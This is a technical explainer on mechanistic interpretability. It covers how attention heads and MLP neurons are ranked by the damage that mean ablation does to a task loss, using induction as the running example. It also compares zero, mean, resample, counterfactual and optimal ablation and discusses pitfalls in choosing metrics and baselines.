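# Mean ablation and the ranking of attention heads and MLP neurons by damage to a task loss

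## Attention heads, MLP neurons and the idea of removing them

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on *ablation*. A researcher overwrites the activation of one part of the network while it runs, leaves the weights unchanged, and measures how much worse the predictions become. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs. Doing this for each attention head and MLP neuron in turn and sorting by the damage ranks them by how much a task depends on each.

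### The residual stream, heads and neurons

A transformer maintains a vector, the *residual stream*, at every token position. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before each layer receives it, so removing one term from the sum also slightly changes the scale at which later layers receive all the others.

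Layers alternate between attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as feed-forward) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of this literature rests, has 12 such layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. Elhage and colleagues write the computation of one head in three steps, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$:

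1. Compute a value vector for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. At position $i$, take a weighted average of the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. Multiply by an output matrix and add the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at position $i$.

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the *attention pattern*. They are positive, sum to one for each $i$, and in a language model cover only position $i$ and earlier positions. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from position $j$. Position $i$ is said to attend to position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The head uses separate matrices to produce the pattern and the output, so where it attends is a separate question from what it moves from there.

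Elhage and colleagues point out that each head can be treated as having its own output matrix, with the heads' results added together. This is algebraically the same as the usual textbook description, in which the results are stacked together and put through one large output matrix. It makes sense to remove a single head because its output is a separate term in the sum, so overwriting it leaves the other heads of the same layer unchanged. Later layers do change, because they take the altered stream as input, and any resulting harm counts towards the head's damage.

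An MLP layer works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. Its output is also a sum, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out neuron by neuron. With slightly simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, v_n + b, \qquad a_n(x) = \phi(k_n \cdot x + c_n).$$

Neuron $n$ compares the stream $x$ with an input vector $k_n$, adds a bias $c_n$, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. The result is a number $a_n$ that scales an output vector $v_n$. Since $v_n$ is fixed after training, only $a_n$ varies with the input, and ablating the neuron means overwriting $a_n$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that $k_n$ picks out a pattern in the preceding text and $v_n$ encodes the tokens likely to follow it, but the ablation procedure does not depend on this interpretation.

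A model has far more neurons than heads. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a 12-layer model with a 768-dimensional stream would have 36,864 neurons and 144 heads. The average neuron should therefore matter much less than the average head, so differences between neurons should be harder to measure.

### Loss and nats

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts is *cross-entropy loss*. At one position it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token, and the reported figure is the average over many positions. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*. The loss at a position is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave one half, and 2.30 nats if it gave one in ten. Because the scale is logarithmic, differences in loss correspond to ratios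 of probability. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.69 nats, the geometric mean of the right token's probability over the tested positions has halved.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, where the model has more context to use. After the early phase of training, the loss was roughly 0.4 nats lower on the later token in models of many sizes, which means that the models gave it about one and a half times the probability. A 0.1-nat increase in loss from an ablation is a quarter of that difference, so it is not small.

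### Induction

The running example throughout is the *induction task*: given a sequence of the form A B ... A, predict B. Take the tokens

river seven coat lamp river

after which induction gives "seven". Ordinary English offers no reason to expect "seven" after "river", and that is the point of using random tokens. Researchers usually build the test by drawing a random sequence and repeating it whole. In the first copy there is nothing to go on. If the tokens come uniformly from a vocabulary of 65,536, the size in the models of Olsson and colleagues, no model can average below 11.1 nats there. In the second copy the context determines every token after the first, and the loss can fall almost to zero.

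Transformers commonly do this with two heads in different layers. In the example, a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "seven", it adds a vector to the stream that records "river" as the previous token. In a later layer, the *induction head* at the second "river" forms a query from that token. The query best matches the key at "seven" because of the vector added there, so the head attends to "seven" and its output raises the logit of "seven".

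Induction uses two heads because an attention weight depends only on the two positions it connects. The stream at "seven" initially contains no information about the word before it, so a head with nothing upstream cannot use that word to favour "seven". Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key of a position with the key of the previous position, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise improve very little with longer context, then showed this improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In GPT-2, the same group also saw signs of another mechanism, in which the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and carries over its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The earlier heads that an induction task depends on may therefore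 differ between models.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. The *induction score* measures the attention half of this definition. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, state it for a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice in a row:

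$$I = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

As before, $A_{i,\,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With five tokens, the second copy of the first token is at position 6, and the formula uses its attention weight on position 2, the position just after the first copy. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the position just after the earlier copy.

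The score has two weaknesses. First, it does not measure what the head does with the token it attends to. One head that Olsson and colleagues found taking part in translation scored 0.85 on their version of the attention test but only 0.20 on copying. Second, scores do not transfer well between papers. Olsson and colleagues averaged over sequences of 25 tokens repeated four times and described a clear subset of heads that stood out. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens repeated twice, in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and report average scores between 0.26 and 0.54, with most heads in a model scoring about alike. The two papers seem unlikely to be measuring the same quantity, so a cut-off from one should not be used in the other without checking it.

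The mechanism just described does not involve MLP neurons, and models with no MLP layers can do induction. In models that have MLP layers, researchers have to find out by experiment whether particular neurons matter for induction.

### What ablation measures

The question behind an ablation is how much worse the model does on the task when a component no longer carries any information about the input. Mean ablation puts the question quite literally. The overwritten activation is the same constant whatever the prompt, so later layers can learn nothing about the prompt from it. If $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$ and $\bar a_c$ its average, the damage is

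$$\Delta_c = L(\text{model with } a_c \text{ set to } \bar a_c) - L(\text{intact model}),$$

with $L$ the average loss on the task.

Attention patterns cannot show how much a head contributes to the task. A plot may show the second "river" attending to "seven", but a head can attend to a telling position and contribute nothing that later layers use. A head can also matter despite a low attention score. In the induction circuit, a previous-token head has a low induction score because it doesn't attend to the position that score measures, yet the induction head depends on it, so removing it should hurt performance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which removing the most heavily attended tokens often had little effect.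 They see these results as the reason the field turned from looking at heads to intervening on them.

Ablating a component also doesn't show that it is *sufficient* for the task. High damage means that the rest of the network, as it stands, does badly without the component, but the task may need other components too. Testing sufficiency requires the reverse experiment, removing everything except the components thought to matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in GPT-2 small. The task was to predict the recipient's name in sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. They kept a circuit of 26 heads, knocked out the other heads, and measured how well the circuit alone did the task.

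Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran a smaller test of the same kind on induction, described in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. In those models, the standard account therefore explains nearly all of what the previous-token head's attention does for the loss, but only about three quarters of what the induction head's attention does.

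### From pruning to circuits

Researchers first ablated attention heads to find out how many were unnecessary. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a trained English-to-French translation model and set the output of one head at a time to zero. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. But when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality held up to about 20% and then fell sharply, so the first result does not mean that the other 88 could all be removed at once. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a learned on-off gate to each encoder head and pruned 38 of 48 for a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a standard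 score of translation quality. The heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the adjacent word or to a verb's subject, were pruned last. (The review by Kadem and Zheng reverses this finding, listing the adjacent-word heads among the least important in that study.) The pruning figure is not comparable with those of Michel and colleagues, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, which gave the surviving heads the chance to take over. Later work has mostly interpreted both results as signs of redundancy, including *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), which also cites more recent studies showing that a head's effect can depend on the context.

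Both papers examined translation quality as a whole. Olsson and colleagues studied a single ability, the use of earlier context, and induction heads, which were suspected of providing it. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations, by zeroing, and found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. They had no such evidence for their largest models, of up to 13 billion parameters, because the number of heads and the compute needed for each run both grow with model size. Later the same year, Wang and colleagues introduced mean ablation to research on circuits. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Zeroing also gave noisy results in their experiments.

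### The procedure in outline

A researcher first chooses a task, such as induction, and the token positions at which to score it, then checks that the intact model does well there, because ablation can't damage an ability the model lacks. The researcher then computes the replacement values, which in mean ablation are each component's average activation over a reference distribution of inputs. The same prompts are run once for each component, with only that component overwritten, and the intact model's loss is subtracted from the resulting loss to get the damage. Sorting the components by damage gives the ranking. To test whether the damage is specific to the task or the model has become worse at everything, the researcher runs the same ablations on other tasks and on ordinary text, and also ablates randomly chosen components. Finally, the researcher repeats the measurement with fresh prompts,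 and where possible on models trained from different random seeds, to see how much of the ranking stays the same.

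## Choosing the task loss and checking the intact model

Damage is the difference between the task loss with and without the ablation. Its size depends on which predictions the loss averages over and how good those predictions were before the ablation.

### Building an induction test set

Researchers build induction prompts in two ways. One is to repeat a whole random sequence. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, uses 50 random tokens repeated four times and averages over five draws. The other is to place a single pair, A B, in unrelated filler and end the prompt on a second A. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, made 2,000 prompts of this kind, each 256 tokens long, with A and B drawn at random from 9,900 vocabulary entries. Each of these prompts gives one scored prediction, whereas a 50-token sequence repeated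 once gives 49.

The single pair is probably the harder test, because the only reason to predict B after A in Xu's prompts is that B followed A once before. With a repeated sequence, a few tokens into the second copy, the earlier tokens are already good evidence that the text is repeating. A model that does badly on Xu's prompts may still have working induction heads, so scores from the two designs are not interchangeable.

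The test sequences use random tokens because a model may have other ways of copying meaningful text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy literally, from "concept" induction heads, which copy meaning. Mean-ablating the token heads in Llama-2-7b broke the copying of nonsense tokens, but the model could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. When prompted to copy code, the ablated model wrote code that did the same thing in a different style. If the test sequences were ordinary words, the concept heads could do some of the copying, and the token heads would look less important than they are.

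Accidental duplicates are a smaller problem. Fifty tokens drawn with replacement from 9,900 contain at least one duplicate about 12% of the time, and a duplicated token has two possible continuations. A sequence of 1,000 tokens would contain around 50 duplicate pairs. Drawing without replacement avoids these duplicates. In the single-pair design, the filler also should not contain A.

The loss should cover only the positions where the context determines the answer. In a repeated sequence, this leaves out the whole first copy and the first token of the second. Including them would roughly halve the measured damage and add noise. The dilution is far worse in the single-pair design, where an ablation that adds 1.5 nats at the one predictable position raises the average over all 256 predictions by only 0.006 nats. The loss at the unpredictable positions is still worth recording separately, since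 an ablation that raises it is harming something other than induction.

### Four ways to score a prediction

Cross-entropy on the correct token is the natural default for induction. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare against, and it registers partial damage even when the model's top guess stays the same. Its main weakness is a *ceiling effect*, in which the intact model does so well that damage hardly shows. Suppose that removing a head lowers the correct token's logit by 2 and changes no other logit. If the intact model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss rises by 1.43 nats. If it gave 0.999, the loss rises by only 0.006 nats, even though the head's contribution to the logit is the same. Repeated sequences are prone to this effect because the intact model's loss on them can be close to zero.

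*Logit difference*, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one, largely avoids the ceiling. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it because logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so components' contributions roughly add up. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. In the task of Wang and colleagues, where a sentence names two people, the obvious wrong answer is the other name. With random tokens, there is no obvious wrong answer. One option is to use another token from the same prompt, which cancels the effect of heads that raise the logit of any token already seen, but the result then depends on which token is chosen. Logit difference can also fall because the wrong token's logit rises, so the two logits need checking separately.

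*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the correct token is the model's first guess. It is easy to understand, but it only changes when the correct token moves into or out of first place. A head can move the correct token from 500th place to third without changing accuracy, while a head with a smaller effect changes it by moving the token from second to first. Xu reports, for example, that in OLMoE 1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ablating one group of heads in the two-name task changed the logit difference but not the accuracy.

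Raw probability is also continuous, but it exaggerates changes in the middle of its range and hides those near the ends. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared it with logit difference in GPT-2 XL, using a task that required recalling facts about a named subject. For the same model and intervention, a ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrate on the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. With a second way of corrupting the prompts, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, on opposite sides of 1.

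The fourth measure ignores the correct answer and asks how far the ablated model's predictions have moved from the intact model's. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models give to token $t$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a reshuffling of probability among wrong tokens. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran into a numerical problem as well: in Pythia-160M, some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to exactly zero, which made the divergence infinite. Working with log-probabilities throughout should avoid this.

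The activation patching guide recommends computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference where they disagree. For induction, measuring both cross-entropy and logit difference seems a sensible minimum. Neither metric distinguishes damage to induction from damage to the model in general, so researchers also measure the loss on ordinary text.

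### Heads whose removal helps

Some ablations lower the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines two heads in GPT-2 small, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, that lower the logit of a token when earlier heads are already predicting it. In the two-name task, these heads normally attend more to the correct name than to the other. When the researchers replaced the input from the earlier heads with activations from prompts with different names, the gap in attention shrank to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. Because the two heads suppress the token the model is about to copy, removing one can make the correct answer more likely, in which case the head's damage is negative.

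A ranking by signed damage puts heads whose ablation lowers the task loss at the bottom, below heads that do nothing. KL divergence puts them near the top because it counts any departure from the intact model. Both rankings are valid, since the two metrics measure different things. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, uses separate scores for how well a circuit performs and how closely its performance matches the intact model's. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the second score penalises methods for correctly identifying components with a negative effect, because including them in the circuit lowers its performance.

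Matching the intact model on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee good performance on others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) built circuits of equal size by editing known ones, then compared their ranking on this kind of score with their behaviour on held-out prompts. In all fourteen tasks, the score ranked some worse circuits above better ones, with between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs in the wrong order.

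### The uninformed loss and normalised damage

A rise of 1.5 nats means that the correct token's probability has fallen to 22% of its former value, as a geometric mean. Whether this is a large part of the model's ability depends on how much ability there was to lose. One reference point is the *uninformed loss*, the loss of a predictor that knows which tokens can occur but nothing about the prompt. For uniform guessing over Xu's 9,900 tokens, it is $\ln 9{,}900$, or about 9.2 nats. Dividing the damage by the intact model's margin over this value gives the *normalised damage*:

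$$\text{normalised damage} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{uninformed}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the intact model. A value of 0 means the ablation did not raise the loss, and 1 means the ablated model does no better than uniform guessing.

Ablating a component might raise the loss by 1.5 nats in each of two models. The first has a clean loss of 0.5 and a margin of 8.7 nats, of which the ablation removes 17%. The second has a clean loss of 6.0 and a margin of 3.2 nats, of which the ablation removes 47%. The probability of the correct token falls from 0.61 to 0.14 in the first model and from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,800 in the second. The component matters equally in both models if judged by raw damage, but nearly three times as much in the second, which could hardly do the task to begin with, if judged by the fraction of the margin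 removed. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper gives only one of these two measures and omits the clean loss.

Within a single model and set of prompts, the denominator is the same for every component, so normalising doesn't change the ranking. Normalising matters when someone compares models or tasks, or applies one cut-off to several of them.

The ratio can exceed 1 because a model can do worse than guess uniformly among the test's 9,900 tokens, which gives a loss of 9.2 nats. An ablated model may put nearly all its probability on a wrong token, such as one that would be common in ordinary English. If its loss rose from 0.5 to 12 nats, the normalised damage would be 1.32. A model may also give probability to tokens that the test never uses. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model left with no information about the answer could well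 have a loss above 9.2.

Measuring the reference point avoids part of this problem. The researcher replaces the first A with an unrelated token, so that nothing in the prompt indicates that B comes next, and measures the intact model's loss on B. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, normalises in a similar way, setting the full model's score to 1 and its score on corrupted inputs to 0. The theoretical value has the advantage of being the same for every model.

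### When the margin is small

With a clean loss of 9.0 nats, the margin is 0.2 nats, so a chance fluctuation of 0.1 nats appears as normalised damage of 50%. With a clean loss of 9.3 nats, the denominator is negative, and harmful ablations appear helpful. *CircuitKIT* has a safeguard against this in another of its ratios, which compares a circuit with a baseline of the same size. If the baseline's score is zero or negative, the program prints a warning flag instead of a number.

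The same thing can happen one prompt at a time. Wu and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about why circuits change between batches and phrasings of prompts, also looked into scores that vary wildly between individual prompts. They defined a model's behaviour $Q$ as the change in a task metric when a prompt goes from a corrupted to a clean version, and the unfaithfulness of a circuit as

$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}} \right|,$$

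so that 0 is a perfect match. In GPT-2 small, on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, most prompts from one template had low values, but one prompt reached 20. For that prompt, $U$ was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and shot up to around 80 with a larger circuit, though a larger circuit should normally match the model better.

The metric in this task was a difference between two probabilities, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. A score of 80 therefore requires $Q_{\text{model}}$ to be 0.025 or less, which means the full model barely reacted to the change in the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that, across prompts, the worst ratios occurred where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was near zero, while the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be *smaller* on those prompts. They conclude that the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a small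 $Q_{\text{model}}$, not from bad circuits. They also found a secondary cause in the model itself, where importance is spread over more connections on prompts with a weak effect, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it.

They recommend summing the numerators and the denominators over all prompts before dividing. Suppose the intact model's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, and the circuit falls short by 0.4 and 0.2. The separate ratios are 0.1 and 10, which average about 5. The ratio of the sums is 0.6 / 4.02, or 0.15, which is a far better summary. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the sums, so the spread across prompts is still worth plotting in raw units. For induction, the equivalent is to average the losses over all prompts and then divide once.

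### Two studies with low baselines

Xu looked for induction heads in three open models with about one billion active parameters each. The search selected every head whose attention to the correct position was at least 50 times what uniform attention would give, which in a 256-token prompt means a weight of roughly 0.2 or more. Xu then zeroed the selected heads together and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The intact models had top-1 accuracies of 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80%. Converted into correct answers out of 2,000 prompts, the results were:

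| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

These baselines are low but well above chance. Even a model that knew which 9,900 tokens to choose from would guess correctly only about once in 10,000 prompts. The drops in the fourth column are too large to be noise, so the experiment supports the claim that the models needed the selected heads for the prompts they got right. A test on natural text also supports this claim for OLMoE. At positions where the next token had already appeared, removing the selected heads reduced top-1 accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, and reduced the logit of the correct token 13.5 times as much.

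However, the models were already wrong on at least 95% of the prompts, so ablation couldn't lower accuracy on them. This *floor effect* makes a fine-grained ranking impossible. In OLMo 1B, ablating a head responsible for a twentieth of the successes would remove one correct answer. The random control is also hard to interpret, since it more than doubled OLMo's score and eliminated most of OLMoE's.

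The oddest result came from a larger ablation in Pythia 1B, where zeroing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight other random sets gave an average of 8.02%, and Xu could not find the cause of the increase. Because zeroing a head adds no information about the prompt, the rest of the network must have been able to recover B on over a third of the prompts, even though the intact model rarely ranked it first. The intact model's top-1 accuracy of 4% therefore seriously understates how much induction it performs, and a continuous measure might have revealed the induction.

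Xu's smallest model has 51 million parameters, too few for the induction prompts to be informative, so Xu trained it on a simpler task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. One of the trained models reached 98% partway through training. Removing four heads cut this to 40%, and removing four others from the same layer left it at 98%. This is much stronger evidence about the four heads than any row of the table gives about the heads it lists.

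Low baselines cause more trouble in a study of neurons by Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four small models and tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom, when and where. They found neurons that seemed to respond to particular roles (Agent, Time, Location, Manner), set those neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model on the task, and measured the change in F1, a score for the overlap between predicted and correct answers. This tests whether the model needs the neurons to *learn* the task, not whether a finished model uses them.

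Before ablation, the four models had overall F1 scores of 2.2%, 6.2%, 7.6% and 5.4% on the examples used for this test. On the full validation set, fine-tuned models scored 45% to 66%, and even models with untrained transformer layers scored 24% to 26%. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the difference to the smaller size of the subsets, but using fewer examples should make an average noisier without lowering it tenfold.

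The neuron results are also single-seed estimates, apparently based on very few test examples. All the overall scores are multiples of 0.2% and all the Time scores are multiples of 1/41, as they would be if the test had 500 examples, 41 of them about time, each marked right or wrong. If so, the paper's finding that Time neurons matter at every model size is based on each model getting one or two fewer answers right. For Location and Manner, the baseline was already 0% in five of the eight cases, so no ablation could have lowered it. Those five cases therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that these roles may lack specialised neurons, which is based on ablation having little or no effect.

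The claim about Agent neurons has better support, because Griffiths and Musolesi repeated that test in GPT-2 and Pythia with five seeds, random controls and no retraining after the ablation. Removing Agent neurons lowered performance by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small and 0.8 in GPT-2 medium, while removing random neurons had almost no effect in either. This fits their claim that the neurons matter less in larger models. The more striking claim, that these neurons hurt performance in larger models, relies on a gain of 14.4 points from removing them in one small model. The closest result to a replication is a gain of 0.5 points in Pythia-410M, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

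### A minimum check

Before ablating anything, a researcher should measure the intact model's loss at the scored positions and its loss on the same prompts with the first A replaced. The difference between the two losses is the margin, which is how much the model gains from the earlier A B pair. How large the margin must be depends on the smallest effect of interest. If the standard error of a damage estimate is 0.05 nats, an effect needs to be about 0.1 nats to be distinguishable from noise. To detect a head that accounts for 5% of the margin, the margin must be at least 2 nats. When accuracy is the metric, the number of prompts the intact model answers correctly matters more than the total number of prompts.

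If the intact model performs too poorly, an easier version of the task may help, such as one with a fully repeated sequence or less filler. Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right is riskier, because accuracy then starts at 100% and can only fall, so almost any disturbance will look like damage to induction. A comparison with random heads is meaningful only if they are tested on the same selected prompts.

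## What replaces the component: zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

After the intact model passes that check, the researcher must choose what to put in a component's place. Later layers add up whatever they receive, so "removing" a head always means giving them some other vector. The choice of vector can change the measured damage severalfold, and sometimes it reverses the order of two components.

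### A constant part and a varying part

Any activation splits into two parts,

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the reference distribution and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from it on input $x$. The deviations average to zero. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained to reason about mathematics, use this split to compare zero and mean ablation. It is just as useful for the other methods:

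| Method | Value that replaces $a(x)$ | Effect on the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | removes both |
| Mean | $\mu$ | keeps $\mu$, removes $\delta(x)$ |
| Resample | $a(x') = \mu + \delta(x')$ | keeps $\mu$, swaps in another input's deviation |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x)) = \mu + \delta(\pi(x))$ | keeps $\mu$ and whatever the two deviations share |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[L(x, a)]$ | removes $\delta(x)$, puts the best constant in place of $\mu$ |

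Here $x'$ is another input, drawn at random independently of $x$. The function $\pi$ edits the prompt to remove the information the task needs. In the two-name task of Wang and colleagues, for example, $\pi$ replaces the names with random ones. $L(x, a)$ is the loss on $x$ with the component held at the value $a$. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, averages $a(\pi(x))$ over many prompts and uses that constant as the replacement value.

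Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method a *total ablation* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from an edited prompt, does not, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activations may still contain information about it. Adding random noise to an activation, which is also common, does not qualify because the result still depends on the original value.

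### Two heads that change places

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and predicts

$$\hat y = h_A + h_B - 5.$$

Head A always outputs 5. Head B outputs the target $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The intact model outputs $5 + y - 5 = y$, so its squared-error loss is zero.

Zeroing A leaves a prediction of $y - 5$, which is always off by 5, so the damage is 25. Zeroing B leaves a prediction of 0, which is always off by 1, so the damage is 1. Under mean ablation, A keeps its value of 5, so the damage is 0. B's mean is 0, so its damage is again 1. Resampling A changes nothing. Resampling B gives the wrong sign half the time, with a squared error of 4, so the damage is 2. A counterfactual that always flips the target gives B the wrong sign every time, so the damage is 4.

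| Replacement | Damage of A | Damage of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual (target flipped) | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks A first by a wide margin, while every other method ranks B first. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. Deleting A and changing nothing else does make the model fail badly. But A carries no information about the input, and changing the $-5$ to 0 would repair the model after the deletion.

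The size of A's damage under zeroing is also arbitrary. A second model in which A always outputs 100 and the constant is $-100$ makes the same predictions, but the damage from zeroing A there is 10,000. GPT-2 allows the same kind of shift. Its heads add a learned constant to every value vector, and because the attention weights sum to one, that constant passes unchanged to the head's output, where the layer's output bias can cancel it. Two sets of weights can therefore define the same function but give different damages under zeroing. Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation give the same damages for both, because the replacement shifts along with the activation.

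The factor of two between mean and resample ablation of B appears whenever the prediction is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Mean ablation then raises the loss by the variance of the component's contribution, and resampling raises it by the variance of the difference between two independent draws of that contribution, which is twice as large. The two methods therefore give the same ranking on different scales, at least if the intact model makes no errors.

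### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can raise the loss. *Deletion* removes information that the original activation carried about the input. *Spoofing* adds harmful information. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what the other components carry and push later layers into a state that never arose in training.

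They illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead receives its activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

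Induction has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a model has 9,900 possible tokens with equal logits, except that one induction head adds 12 to the logit of the token it copies. The intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.94, for a loss of 0.06 nats. Without the head's contribution, all tokens are equally likely, the loss is 9.2, and the damage is 9.1. If the researcher resamples the head from another random sequence, it adds 12 to the logit of a wrong token, and the damage is 12. The extra 2.9 nats come from the replacement promoting a wrong answer. The head's mean over many sequences adds about 0.001 to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities, so mean ablation in this model is equivalent to deleting the head's contribution.

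Mean ablation can increase the loss even when a component carries no useful information. For example, suppose a component outputs $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the next layer squares that value to give the prediction, in a task where the right answer is always 1. The sign doesn't affect the prediction, but the component's mean is 0, a value it never outputs, so mean ablation changes the prediction from 1 to 0. Resampling the output or fixing it at $+1$ does no damage.

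Li and Janson state that if the model's output is linear in the activation, with coefficients that are independent of it, the mean is the constant that brings the ablated output closest to the intact output in squared distance. Transformers satisfy this condition only approximately, and how closely they do so varies by component.

### Why no independent replacement beats the best constant

Optimal ablation follows from this distinction. Every total ablation removes all the information the component carries about the input, so the one with the lowest loss should involve the least spoofing. The search can be limited to constants because a random replacement can never do better than the best constant.

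To prove this, let $g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x[L(x, a)]$ be the average loss with the component held at $a$, and let $a^*$ be the value that minimises $g$. Now take any replacement $A$, random or not, that is independent of the input. Knowing that $A$ equals some value $a$ says nothing about which input the model has received, so the average loss in those cases is $g(a)$. Averaging over all the values $A$ can take gives

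$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \ge g(a^*).$$

Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides turns this into a statement about damage. $A$ is a fixed number in zero and mean ablation, and the component's activation on another input in resample ablation. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt.

The result holds for any loss function, but in practice it depends on three conditions. The constant must be optimal for the prompts on which the researcher measures the damage. The search must actually find the minimum, which Li and Janson try to do by gradient descent starting from the mean. The competing methods must not have extra freedom. For example, a single constant for every token position is not guaranteed to do better than a separate mean for each position.

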